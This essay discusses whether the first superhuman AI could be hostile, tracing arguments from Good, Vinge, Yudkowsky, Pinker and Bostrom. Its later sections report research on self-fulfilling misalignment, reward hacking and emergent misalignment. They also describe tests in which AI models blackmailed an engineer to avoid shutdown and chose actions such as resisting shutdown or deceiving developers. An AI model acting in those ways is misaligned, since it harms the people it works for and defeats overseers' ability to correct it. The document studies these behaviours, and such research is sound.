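# The "Frankenstein" objection: could the first superhuman AI turn out hostile, and what has been said in reply

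## The optimist's argument and the objection to it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point in history at which machines more intelligent than people begin to drive technical progress, so that older forecasts stop applying. Writers disagree about whether it will come, how fast, and whether anyone should welcome it. Optimists expect it to make life far better, because the machines would solve problems that people cannot. *The Ethics of the Singularity* (2015), a commentary from the Boston public broadcaster WGBH, counts among them the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hopes for an end to disease and for lives that outlast the limits of the human body. The usual objection is that the machine might turn on its makers.

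"Frankenstein objection" is an informal label for that rejoinder, not an established technical term. It refers to the scientist in Mary Shelley's novel whose creature turns on him. Isaac Asimov's "Frankenstein complex" is a fear of robots rather than an argument about them. Researchers mostly discuss the same worry as a problem of alignment, meaning the match between what an AI pursues and what its makers, or people in general, want it to pursue.

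A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work. "The first AI" here means the first system to reach that level. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in ability that would follow once machines could design better machines. Some writers use "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" interchangeably. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), for example, apply both to a chain of events in which human-level AI leads, fairly rapidly, to systems far more capable than biological humanity as a whole. The terms are clearer if "intelligence explosion" refers to the mechanism and "singularity" to the break in history it would cause.

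### Good's argument and its condition

The optimist's argument goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine than people can. That one could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, since they could leave all later inventing to it and its successors.

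The argument requires the first machine to be already past the human level, and Good thought the final step past it would be cheap. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there is no reason to build a machine with a man's intelligence, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, quotes Good's answer that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but twice the money would probably buy an ultraintelligent one. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) had described the stages in more detail. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine to match a human baby would cost many times as much, and one to match the baby Newton would cost a small percentage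 more. The engineers would then educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

The optimist's argument needs two more steps to show that the outcome would be good for people. The first is that intelligence can solve the problems people most want solved. Good expected medicine to advance by giant strides every month. He also expected the machines to give political and economic advice, partly to offset two problems they would cause: overpopulation once disease had gone, and unemployment once cheap robots did the work. The second step is that the machines would use their intelligence on people's behalf. Good never simply asserted this, and his 1965 paper made it a condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

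Good's condition is that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it, which Barrat takes as an admission that they would not know by themselves. Because the instructions come from the machine, it must be docile before anyone has it under control. The steps about design and redesign give no reason to expect that early docility, since a machine could be just as good at designing its successor whether or not it had any tendency to help people. The optimist therefore has to find support for the condition somewhere else.

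Good attached some condition of this sort each time he presented the idea. The machines of 1962 had to be "properly 'motivated'" before their advice was worth having. Earlier still, Good (1959), in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture that he had given at IBM in December 1958, said that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. People who repeat the argument often leave the condition out, as Barrat complains. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, an online collection, puts a full stop after the words "need ever make". In fairness, Good was not consistent either. Elsewhere in the 1965 paper he predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century and would be the last invention people need make, and there he mentioned no condition at all. (The date was wrong,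 as was his 1962 guess of 1978, but the argument concerns what follows if somebody builds the machine, whenever that is.)

The Frankenstein objection is that no one can take Good's condition for granted, but it leaves the rest of his argument intact. Those who raise it agree with the optimist about what the machine could do, and the objection depends on that agreement, because a weak machine with bad aims would be little more than a nuisance. A critic who doubts that machines can think, or that each improvement would speed up the next, is making a different objection, and if that critic is right, there will be no superhuman AI to welcome or fear.

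### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Late in life he took this back. He received the Computer Pioneer Award for 1998 (IEEE Computer Society, *Irving John (Jack) Good*), and the organisers asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person but did not read it aloud at the ceremony. Barrat later obtained a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for decades. In it Good quoted his old opening sentence and said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and added, "He thinks we are lemmings."

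This is thin evidence. It consists of a few sentences in a playful autobiography, which record a change of opinion and give only part of an argument for it. Competition between countries explains why people would build the machine in a hurry and fail to hold it back, but not why its aims would be bad. Good seems by then to have assumed that they would be, much as careless optimists assume the opposite.

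The reversal is also smaller than Barrat suggests. Barrat had counted Good among optimists like Kurzweil, and he describes the note as a U-turn. Good did change which outcome he expected, but he had already named both in the IBM lecture, some forty years before the biography. He said then that the explosion might lead "to a Utopia or to the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled the problems people gave them.

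### Vinge's version

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, expressed both hope and fear in an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) called the creation of greater-than-human intelligence a singularity, which it defined as "a point where our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge noted that the mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word in a remark about accelerating progress, though von Neumann appeared to have ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge thought greater-than-human intelligence was essential to the singularity, and that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches.

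Vinge explained the break by comparing it with evolution. Animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because each variation has to be tried out in the world. People can run the trials in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials at much higher speed would be to us what we are to animals, and they would work on creating still more intelligent machines, at shorter and shorter intervals. Vinge allowed that greater-than-human intelligence could also arise in other ways, including through large computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

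Vinge wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. An ultraintelligent machine, he argued, would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison directly challenges Good's word "docile", and it has some force, since among the creatures we know, a large lead in intelligence has not made the cleverer one a servant. But the comparison is imperfect, because human engineers would design at least the first machine, while rabbits did not design people. Vinge acknowledged this human influence when he wrote that we have the freedom to establish initial conditions, even if it is unclear which ones would be right.

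He thought things could get "pretty bad". Human extinction was one possibility, though not the one he found most frightening. He imagined a world that used minds of roughly human ability as components of larger ones. Some would only process signals. Others might be very humanlike, but so single-mindedly devoted to their task that today they would be put in a mental hospital. At the other extreme, he imagined a golden age in which people became their own successors, progress continued, and lives could last as long as the universe. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly. Even this troubled him, because a mind that kept growing for so long might have little fellow-feeling left for the one it had started as.

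Vinge called himself a technological optimist, but said he would feel more comfortable viewing these events from a distance of a thousand years than of twenty. He was confident about what the technology could do and unsure what it would do to people. The optimist's argument tends to treat confidence about the first as confidence about the second. Vinge expressed the same mixture of confidence and doubt in the abstract of the symposium version, where he predicted that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived, and then asked whether people could guide events so as to survive.

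### The objection in three claims

Written out in full, the objection runs as follows:

1. The first AI may have aims that differ from ours.
2. An AI with such aims would act against us.
3. People could not put the mistake right.

The objection works only if the first AI might not share our aims, the difference would lead it into conflict with people, and people could not find and repair the fault. If the AI is sure to share our aims, it has no reason to harm us. If its aims differ but do not lead to conflict, it could be harmless, like a machine that cares only about proving theorems and is content with the computer it already has. If people can repair the fault, a hostile first AI is an accident, perhaps a terrible one, but they can then build a better one and collect the benefits that the optimist promised. Short statements of the objection usually mention only the difference in aims and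 leave the reader to supply the other two conditions.

The word "ours" is ambiguous, because the makers of an AI may want things that other people do not. A system that faithfully served one government could in effect be hostile to everyone else. Good saw a version of this problem in 1962, when he proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, controlled by the United Nations, because he feared that several would come into conflict.

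The objection as worded above, with "may" in the claim about aims, is the weak form: the first AI could turn out hostile. Julius Lukasiewicz expressed it in 1974, writing that human survival may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine may take over and make the human race redundant. lukeprog (2012) reproduces the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments on the forum Less Wrong. The strong form is that a hostile outcome is likely, as in Good's biographical note of 1998.

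The weak form of the objection refutes only unconditional optimism, the view that superhuman AI will make life far better whatever its makers do. That view treats the good outcome as guaranteed, so a real possibility of the bad one is enough to refute it. Good's 1965 paper is unaffected, because it had already conceded that possibility by attaching a condition. Refuting someone who merely thinks the odds are favourable requires the strong form, which denies that we should expect a docile superintelligence. Even the strong form is compatible with the conditional claim that a docile superintelligence would be a great benefit.

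The strong form is much harder to establish. Suppose, for illustration, that someone gives an 80 per cent chance to differing aims, the same chance to harmful conduct given such aims, and the same again to the failure of every attempt at repair given such conduct. The chance of all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. With 70 per cent at each step it falls to 34 per cent, and with 20 per cent to under 1 per cent. The weak form still holds in all these cases, though it is much less alarming at the last figure. An optimist can therefore resist the strong form by casting moderate doubt on each claim or serious doubt on one. To refute the weak form, the optimist would have to show that at least one of the claims is close to impossible.

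This arithmetic helps the optimist less if the claims are linked. The great ability that makes an AI with wrong aims dangerous might also let it defeat attempts at repair. In that case the second and third figures are both near 100 per cent, and the overall risk depends almost entirely on how likely the wrong aims are.

### Malice, indifference and misguided benevolence

"Hostile" here describes an AI that seriously harms people, for whatever reason. The label brings to mind a malicious AI, one that wants people to suffer or die. In *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, a *Fortune* article published the year before Good's paper, Burck (1964) counted Frankenstein's monster, who tortured and destroyed his creator, among the old fears that the computer was making real.

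An indifferent AI would pursue other goals without regard for what happened to people. Sotala, in *14 objections against AI/Friendly AI/The Singularity answered*, compares it to builders who burn down a forest to put up luxury housing, though they have nothing against the animals that live there. Sotala grants that there is no reason to assume an AI would be actively hostile, but holds that indifference in a very powerful one is dangerous in itself. Yampolskiy (2015) likewise writes that mere indifference to human values, including human survival, could be enough to threaten humanity's existence. Showing only that machines would bear no grudges therefore leaves the objection largely intact, because the claim that an AI with different aims would act against us does not depend on the AI hating us.

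Misguided benevolence is harm done by an AI that is trying to help. In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), machines follow a directive to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They carry it out by interfering in every part of human life, and they lobotomise those who resist. Sotala describes a milder case, in which the makers build an AI to care about many human values but don't think to include others because they take them for granted. People would survive in the resulting society but might find it repulsive.

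This last kind of hostility is a problem for Good's own remedy. In the IBM lecture, he recommended giving an AI the aim of serving human beings, which would make it neither malicious nor indifferent. But more than ten years earlier, Williamson had given the machines in his story almost the same aim, and they cause harm by carrying it out.

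## Is the fear of a hostile machine only a story?

Williamson's helpful machines are fictional, as are Frankenstein's creature and most of the other examples that come to mind when people worry about AI. A common reply to the objection is therefore that people mistake a plot from novels and films for a forecast. The simplest version of this reply is only a claim about where the fear came from. A more serious version is that the machines in these stories act from human motives, which a real machine would have no reason to have.

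### Shelley, Čapek and Asimov

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the student Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life, finds it horrible to look at and abandons it. The creature bears no ill will at first. It learns to speak by secretly watching a family, and turns violent only after they and everyone else it meets have driven it away. After killing Victor's young brother, it tells Victor, "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," and asks him to make it a companion. Victor starts to make one but destroys it unfinished, and the creature kills his closest friend and his bride. The novel is an odd source for a warning about machines, because the creature has roughly the needs of an abandoned child. Anyone who took the novel as a guide to AI would conclude that the makers should treat the AI kindly.

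Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from a Czech word for forced labour. A factory makes artificial workers out of synthetic living matter and sells them worldwide. They have no feelings and do not mind the work. A visitor, Helena, pities them and persuades one of the factory's scientists to make some of them more like people. Čapek's robots, too, rebel after they have acquired something human. They kill every human being except one, a builder whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

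When Isaac Asimov began writing robot stories in 1939, he was already tired of plots in which scientists create robots that destroy them, as he complained in the introduction to *The Rest of the Robots* (1964). He preferred to think of a robot as one more artefact. Engineers put hilts on knives, banisters on stairs and insulation on wires, and he saw no reason why they should not fit safeguards to robots too. In his stories, these safeguards are the Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human being. His fictional manufacturers try hard to calm the public's "Frankenstein complex", sometimes by hiding facts that they think people would misunderstand.

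Asimov was right that an invention won't necessarily turn on its maker. But his comparison of robots to other products assumes that engineers know which safeguards are needed, and they have often learned that from accidents with earlier models. The comparison gives us reason to expect that people will try to make robots safe, but not that their first attempt will work.

### Why a machine would not resent us

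Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the non-profit Singularity Institute, developed the more serious form of the reply. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), he called anthropomorphic thinking, which here means ascribing human motives to a machine without a reason to think it has them, "the curse of futurists". He argued that people do this easily because their ancestors only had to deal with human minds, so we get no warning when our instincts for reading other minds stop working.

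Yudkowsky's main example is a punch on the nose. People who are punched usually punch back, and need self-restraint not to. A young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. If it knew more about people, it could work out that the blow was deliberate and that the fist would follow if it moved. It could then try to block the fist, change the attacker's decision or remove the motive behind it. Hitting back would not be an obvious option, since it seems only to damage a person. To see any use in it, the AI would have to understand that it and the attacker are like opponents in a game, and that people strike less often when they expect to be hit back. It would also have to judge that the benefit outweighed the drawbacks. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, because onlookers who saw the AI hit a human would want it destroyed.

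People skip this reasoning because they have an instinct for retaliation, which evolved because it discouraged further attacks. Yudkowsky calls such an instinct a complex functional adaptation, meaning a trait with many parts that have to work together. Natural selection builds such traits over many generations, and they do not appear in source code by themselves. He made the same argument about selfishness. Selection acts mainly on individuals, so human goals centre on the person who has them. We therefore tend to imagine an unselfish mind as one that has suppressed its selfishness and might break free, but he thought an AI would have no selfishness to suppress. The argument also applies to rebellion, because our ancestors lived in tribes where rank affected who ate and who found a mate, and they evolved to resent low rank and to overthrow chiefs. Yudkowsky wrote that an AI might even try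 to exterminate humanity, but that it would not make speeches about how humans had had their time.

People who argued with Yudkowsky often answered that retaliation is sometimes useful, so an intelligent machine would adopt it anyway. Yudkowsky agreed that an AI might retaliate as a means to some other goal, but denied that it would come to want retaliation for its own sake. Human neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, so people need ready-made reactions. A processor that runs two billion steps a second can work out each time whether retaliating serves its goals. Turning the conclusion into a fixed drive would save perhaps 1 per cent of its time, or far less, and would make it retaliate even when that defeated its goals.

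Others objected that engineers might reproduce human instincts by breeding AIs through artificial evolution. Yudkowsky replied that they would have to recreate the particular pressures that shaped us. To reproduce our habit of sincerely overrating ourselves, for example, they would need a society of AIs that competed, cooperated and lied to one another, and that had something like faces that could reveal their lies. He thought nobody would do this by accident, but said he couldn't promise that nobody would try it deliberately.

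The argument is persuasive for the sort of machine he had in mind, one whose programmers deliberately design its goals, and it makes the plots of Shelley and Čapek look unlikely. But it covers only what an AI would want for its own sake, not what it might do as a means to something else.

### From malice to indifference

Yudkowsky argued that Hollywood had trained people to worry about the wrong things, not that they had nothing to worry about. One of his examples is an AI that controls a city's traffic. Its makers give it the goal of reducing congestion without connecting that goal to the reasons people want to get anywhere. Such a system might start running over pedestrians to raise average speeds. It would do this without a grudge against them or a fanatical belief in traffic, because its goal would not include avoiding harm to people.

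Human kindness, like hatred, is a product of evolution, so the argument that an AI would not naturally hate people also implies that it would not naturally feel affection for them. Yudkowsky considered whether people could earn an AI's goodwill by treating it well, the remedy *Frankenstein* suggests. He thought that almost any intelligent agent, whatever its goals, would find it useful to stay on good terms with its rough equals, because they have things it wants and can hurt it. That reason no longer applies once the AI neither needs nor fears people. Human friends often stay loyal after the friendship stops benefiting them, but this trait also evolved, and an AI would have it only if programmers had built it in.

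Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, illustrated the mistake of assuming that other minds share human desires with old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. He suggested that the artist had never asked whether a giant insect would find her attractive. He also put the objection in the form many people now know: "The AI does not hate you, nor does it love you", but you are made of atoms that it can use for something else. He made the same point about a machine whose goal is to make paperclips in an exchange with the economist Bryan Caplan, who had doubts about the danger. Caplan (2016) printed Yudkowsky's list of claims and readily agreed with one of them, that AIs are not "automatically nice".

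This restatement avoids the charge of anthropomorphism, but it requires an argument that the old version hardly needed. Hatred would give a machine an obvious reason to attack people. If the machine is merely indifferent, proponents have to explain why a system whose goal is to make paperclips or shorten journeys would come into conflict with people at all, and why the conflict would be serious. The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation.

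### What the origin of the fear shows

The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts the first half of Yudkowsky's argument and is much less worried about the rest. In a short essay for the website Edge in 2015, and later in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker argued that stories of AI takeover project the psychology of a domineering male onto the idea of intelligence. Being able to solve problems is one thing and wanting power is another. They occur together in human beings because we are products of a competitive process, and engineers need not combine them. Against a machine that hates or wants to rule, this is a good argument. It does not reach the traffic controller, which wants neither revenge nor power. (Pinker answers that sort of case separately, on the ground that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people meant by their instructions.)

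The simpler reply, that the fear comes from fiction, proves little by itself. H. G. Wells described a time machine in a novel of 1895 and atomic bombs in one of 1914, and only the bombs have been built. The fear should be judged by whether it has other grounds, and it does. Good's condition that the machine be docile came from his argument about machine design, and none of the three claims that make up the objection refers to a story.

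Fiction can still distort people's sense of how likely a hostile machine is. Yudkowsky observed that drama needs a challenge, and that the most visible kind is a clash of wills. Writers therefore have a reason to give machines a will opposed to ours whether or not real ones would have it, so a thousand films about robot revolts are no better evidence than one. Someone who fears hostile machines only because of those films has no good reason to. Fiction can also be falsely reassuring, since audiences like the heroes to win and villains who explain their plans are easier to stop.

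Critics who speak of a "Frankenstein syndrome" often argue instead that the fear draws attention away from duller harms such as biased decisions, surveillance and lost jobs. This may be true, and it is a reason to care how newspapers and governments divide their attention, but the fear could still be correct. The restated objection also has more in common with these duller harms than the critics sometimes allow, because a program that denies loans unfairly or sends traffic through a playground does harm without malice.

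### Machines that learn from the stories

Yudkowsky's 2001 argument depended on how he expected engineers to build an AI. He said the theory of intelligence behind his argument was not based on neural networks, but the leading systems of the 2020s are large language models, a kind of neural network that learns to predict text from an enormous body of human writing. In this first stage, called pretraining, the model learns facts, styles and ways of reasoning. In later stages, called post-training, its makers shape it into an assistant. The training text is full of people and fictional machines taking revenge, even though nobody writes an instinct for revenge into the code.

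Yudkowsky expected a young AI to have read archives of the internet and found thousands of hints that humans hit back when attacked. In a footnote he granted that a fairly stupid AI might copy that response from human literature, though he thought it might just as easily burst into tears and accuse the attacker of not loving it. He treated taking responses from human literature this way as a sign of poor design, but it now fairly describes a risk in the ordinary way of building AI.

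Anthropic has published a constitution that describes the character it wants its Claude models to have. In it, the company explains that it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default, because Claude learned from human text. *Open Character Training* (2025) notes that when earlier experiments deliberately pushed models into misbehaving, the "evil" characters they produced were often closer to a cartoon villain than to a realistically malicious agent. A model can produce a villain's lines without feeling resentment, but it can still harm people if it has access to email or computer systems and acts as the villain would.

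The charge of anthropomorphism is therefore somewhat weaker for language models. They learned by imitating human writing, which is a reason to expect human-like behavior from them. Experiments are needed to find out how much the stories about AI influence that behavior.

### Does text about hostile AI make AI worse?

Researchers call this possibility self-fulfilling misalignment. Early in 2025, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, by Hu, Wright and colleagues, described a preliminary experiment at Anthropic on reward hacking, which means getting a high score in training by cheating instead of doing the task. Training on documents that discussed Claude's tendency to cheat, without demonstrating it, could increase or decrease cheating. Later training aimed at the model's behaviour greatly reduced the tendency.

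Models that learn one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes start to behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In another Anthropic experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) observed this under realistic training conditions in models that had learned reward hacking, a form of cheating. According to the summary in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), the wider misbehaviour disappeared when they used additional documents to break the association between reward hacking and being bad. This suggests that the model had learned from human writing to associate cheating with a generally bad character, and then played that character.

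The most direct test is in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained four small language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on about 550 billion tokens (fragments of text). One model learned from ordinary web text. For another, they filtered out most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The last two learned from the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of synthetic documents about AIs in difficult situations. The AIs misbehaved in one model's documents and behaved well in the other's. Some documents imitated science fiction and film plots, and others were written as research papers, news articles or textbook chapters.

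The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving the developers. They had written synthetic documents to match 2,671 of these scenarios. The rest came from textbook material and had no matching documents. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
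|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The filtered model is the best evidence that existing writing about AI does some harm, since it chose the bad action noticeably less often on both sets of questions. But the filter removed nearly everything about AI, including sober warnings from safety researchers, so the result does not show that frightening stories in particular are responsible. Adding more bad examples had a small effect on the questions that matched the added documents and no effect on the others. Adding good examples had a far larger effect, which carried over to the unmatched questions. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on examples of well-behaved AI chose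 badly 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the ordinary one. Unexpectedly, the model trained on extra bad examples also ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away if the model's early training included many examples of it.

The study has clear limits, most of which the researchers state. Choosing between two written answers is very different from acting in the world, and models this small cannot carry out complicated plans. The researchers could not afford to repeat the training from different random starting points, and they left out the intensive reinforcement learning (training by reward) that leading companies now use.

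OpenAI's researchers examined that last gap in March 2026, in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* They gave one copy of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini 230,000 of the good documents, another copy the same number of bad ones and a third copy neither. All three were then trained in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but had no safety training. On questions like those of Tice and colleagues, the copies still differed in the expected order, though by less. In more varied conversations, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and both copies did as well as the untreated one or better. When the models acted as agents with tools, OpenAI found no significant difference on average. The researchers warn that other documents, larger amounts or earlier use in training might work better. Still, the results count against the view that villainous robots in the training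 text are a main cause of misconduct.

Anthropic is more inclined to blame the stories. In 2025 it reported tests in which models from several companies, placed in a fictional workplace, sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Its own Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 per cent of runs. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* quotes the company's later explanation on X that the original source of the behaviour was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The post began with "We believe", a qualification the headline leaves out.

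Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give a technical account in *Teaching Claude Why*. They think that Claude's safety training at the time was mostly ordinary conversation and did not cover situations in which the model acts through tools. In those situations, they suggest, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI, "most likely" from science fiction. In support, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario was not called Claude, although it also behaved badly quite often when it was. They also wrote new stories about AIs that behave admirably, none of them specifically about blackmail. Training on a large set of documents about the constitution, with an emphasis on such stories, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

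The experiments with new stories show that stories can improve a model's conduct, but not that earlier stories had spoiled it, since new stories could help whatever the cause. A direct test would be to train a comparable model without the science fiction and see whether it still resorted to blackmail, which these experiments did not do. The filtered model of Tice and colleagues comes closest, but it was too small to be tested for blackmail.

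The two companies' results may conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's documents described a particular character, and its later training rewarded harmless conduct, so the documents and the training could reinforce each other. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the public version of the report, says that the advantage lasted through that later training. OpenAI's documents were about AIs in general, and the training that followed did not address good conduct. If that explains the difference, what a model reads about AI matters mainly where later training supports it or does not address the same behavior.

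Anthropic reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail entirely in the original test, but says its methods cannot yet rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action on its own in some circumstances. Work on emergent misalignment gives a reason for that caution. In an interview summarised by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the researcher Owain Evans guesses that models act mostly through characters learned in training, with no wholly alien agent hidden underneath. But he also describes attempts to correct models that had learned bad behaviour, for example by mixing good data in with the bad. The models then seemed almost entirely well behaved in ordinary tests, but the misbehaviour often returned when a prompt resembled the setting where they had first learned it.

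## Would greater intelligence bring good will?

A machine that inherits neither hatred nor affection might still arrive at good will by reasoning. On this view, an AI clever enough to overpower people would also be clever enough to see that it ought not to. This reply goes further than the charge of anthropomorphism. If it were correct, it would refute even the weak form of the objection, because a superintelligence with bad aims would be impossible and Good's condition would be met automatically.

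The argument has three steps:

1. There are moral truths that hold whatever anyone happens to want.
2. A superintelligence would discover them.
3. Discovering them would move it to act on them.

### What each step needs

Step 1 is moral realism. One way to deny it is to hold that "killing is wrong" expresses an attitude rather than stating a fact. If that is right, there are no moral facts for the machine to discover, but moral argument would still have a point. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts moral realism, yet remarks in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) that he debates the merits of ethical positions almost daily.

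Step 2 requires that every sufficiently intelligent agent could learn the moral truths, however its makers had built it. General scepticism about moral knowledge plays only a minor role in current philosophy. But someone who accepts that people know cruelty is wrong might still doubt that every such agent could learn it, since the knowledge may depend on having felt pain or sympathy.

Step 3 depends on moral internalism, the view that moral judgement and motive go together. The strong version holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something necessarily has some motive to do it. Externalists think a person can know what is right without caring about it. Many internalists hold only a weaker version, in which the motive appears in people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and other motives can override it. A superintelligence might not meet those conditions,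 and a faint moral motive would do little to restrain one that strongly wanted to make paperclips.

Häggström calls the whole package the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey that gives some idea of how many philosophers would accept it. About 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics (the study of what moral claims are) accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41 per cent internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would hold both. The true share is probably lower, since Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists. The survey does not show whether these views are correct, but an optimist who uses this argument relies on a combination that most specialists seem to reject.

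Dung also argues that even strong internalism would not help. His example is the amoralist, who understands moral theory very well but feels no pull to act on it. Strong internalists do not usually deny that such people exist, only that their moral statements are genuine moral judgements, since amoralists use the words without fully meaning them. The same would go for a superintelligence that said killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips. Internalism would imply only that the statement was insincere, so it gives no assurance that the AI would refrain from killing.

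### Yudkowsky's wager and Hall's evolved ethics

Yudkowsky was at first optimistic on this question. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999), he wrote that our role in the cosmos is "to become or create our successors". That December, in the mailing-list message *Re: purpose of AIs*, he said the purpose of AI was to create something substantially smarter than a human and so end human history "before it gets ugly", for instance through a war fought with nanotechnology. He admitted that nobody knew what would come after, but thought it was probably better than sticking with human minds until they blew themselves up.

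Years later he described the reasoning behind this as something like a wager in which building the AI loses nothing. If moral value existed, a superintelligence would probably discover what it was, and if it didn't, a world in which the AI killed everyone would be no worse than the present one.

While Yudkowsky still held this view, Dan Fabulich objected in *Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (1999) that objective value and no value at all are not the only possibilities, because a goal can have value only to the agent who holds it. This is enough to refute the wager. People value their own lives, so an AI that killed them would destroy something that mattered to them, even if it had no objective value. The wager also assumes that an AI that discovered moral value would act on it.

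By 2001 Yudkowsky was arguing that programmers would have to make an AI friendly on purpose. In June 2002, in a message headed *Re: QUES: CFAI*, he treated objective morality as an open question, and wrote that without it individuals could legitimately disagree even about the value of life. He has since told readers to assume that a different person with the same name wrote anything of his from 2001 or earlier. (That disclaimer takes in *Creating Friendly AI* as well, although he repeated its warning about anthropomorphism in 2008.)

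The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall defended a version that relies less on moral realism. In the essay "Ethics for Machines" (2000) and the book *Beyond AI* (2007), he treated moral codes as products of evolution that last because the groups that keep them cooperate better and prosper. He thought machines could surpass people morally as well as intellectually, and that we have a duty to build such machines if we can. Like Good, he made the happy outcome depend on what the builders did. But a code that survives because cooperation is useful has the limit that Yudkowsky saw in goodwill between equals, and would do little to protect people once machines no longer needed them.

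Others argue from history that human beings have become less violent and more inclusive as their culture advanced, so a more advanced mind might be kinder still. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists this among the common arguments against worrying and rejects it in a sentence. The trend is some evidence about people, who started with a capacity for sympathy and learned to extend it, but an AI might have no such capacity.

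### The orthogonality thesis

The standard counter-argument is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. He pictures intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with possible agents scattered over the whole graph. On this view, an AI of any ability could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

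The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very stupid system could not hold a very complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid would soon lose its intelligence. Bostrom sees no other limit on which goals an intelligent system could have, because by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end, and an agent can use that skill to pursue any goal.

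David Hume thought that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every moral truth and still not be moved to act on any of them. But Bostrom does not want his orthogonality thesis to depend on Hume, and gives three ways it could hold even if Hume was wrong. The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs recommended. It might be highly intelligent without acquiring the beliefs that would motivate it. Or engineers might build a powerful system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

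Bostrom argues similarly about moral truth. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but Bostrom replies that the man could still be an excellent planner. Likewise, even if a fully rational agent would grasp the moral facts and obey them, an AI might plan superbly while lacking some other faculty that full rationality requires.

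There is some truth to the complaint that Bostrom wins by definition, since he excludes from "intelligence" anything that might make an agent good. But he chose this definition because he wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system that plans well enough can change the world whether or not a philosopher would call it rational.

### From possible to likely

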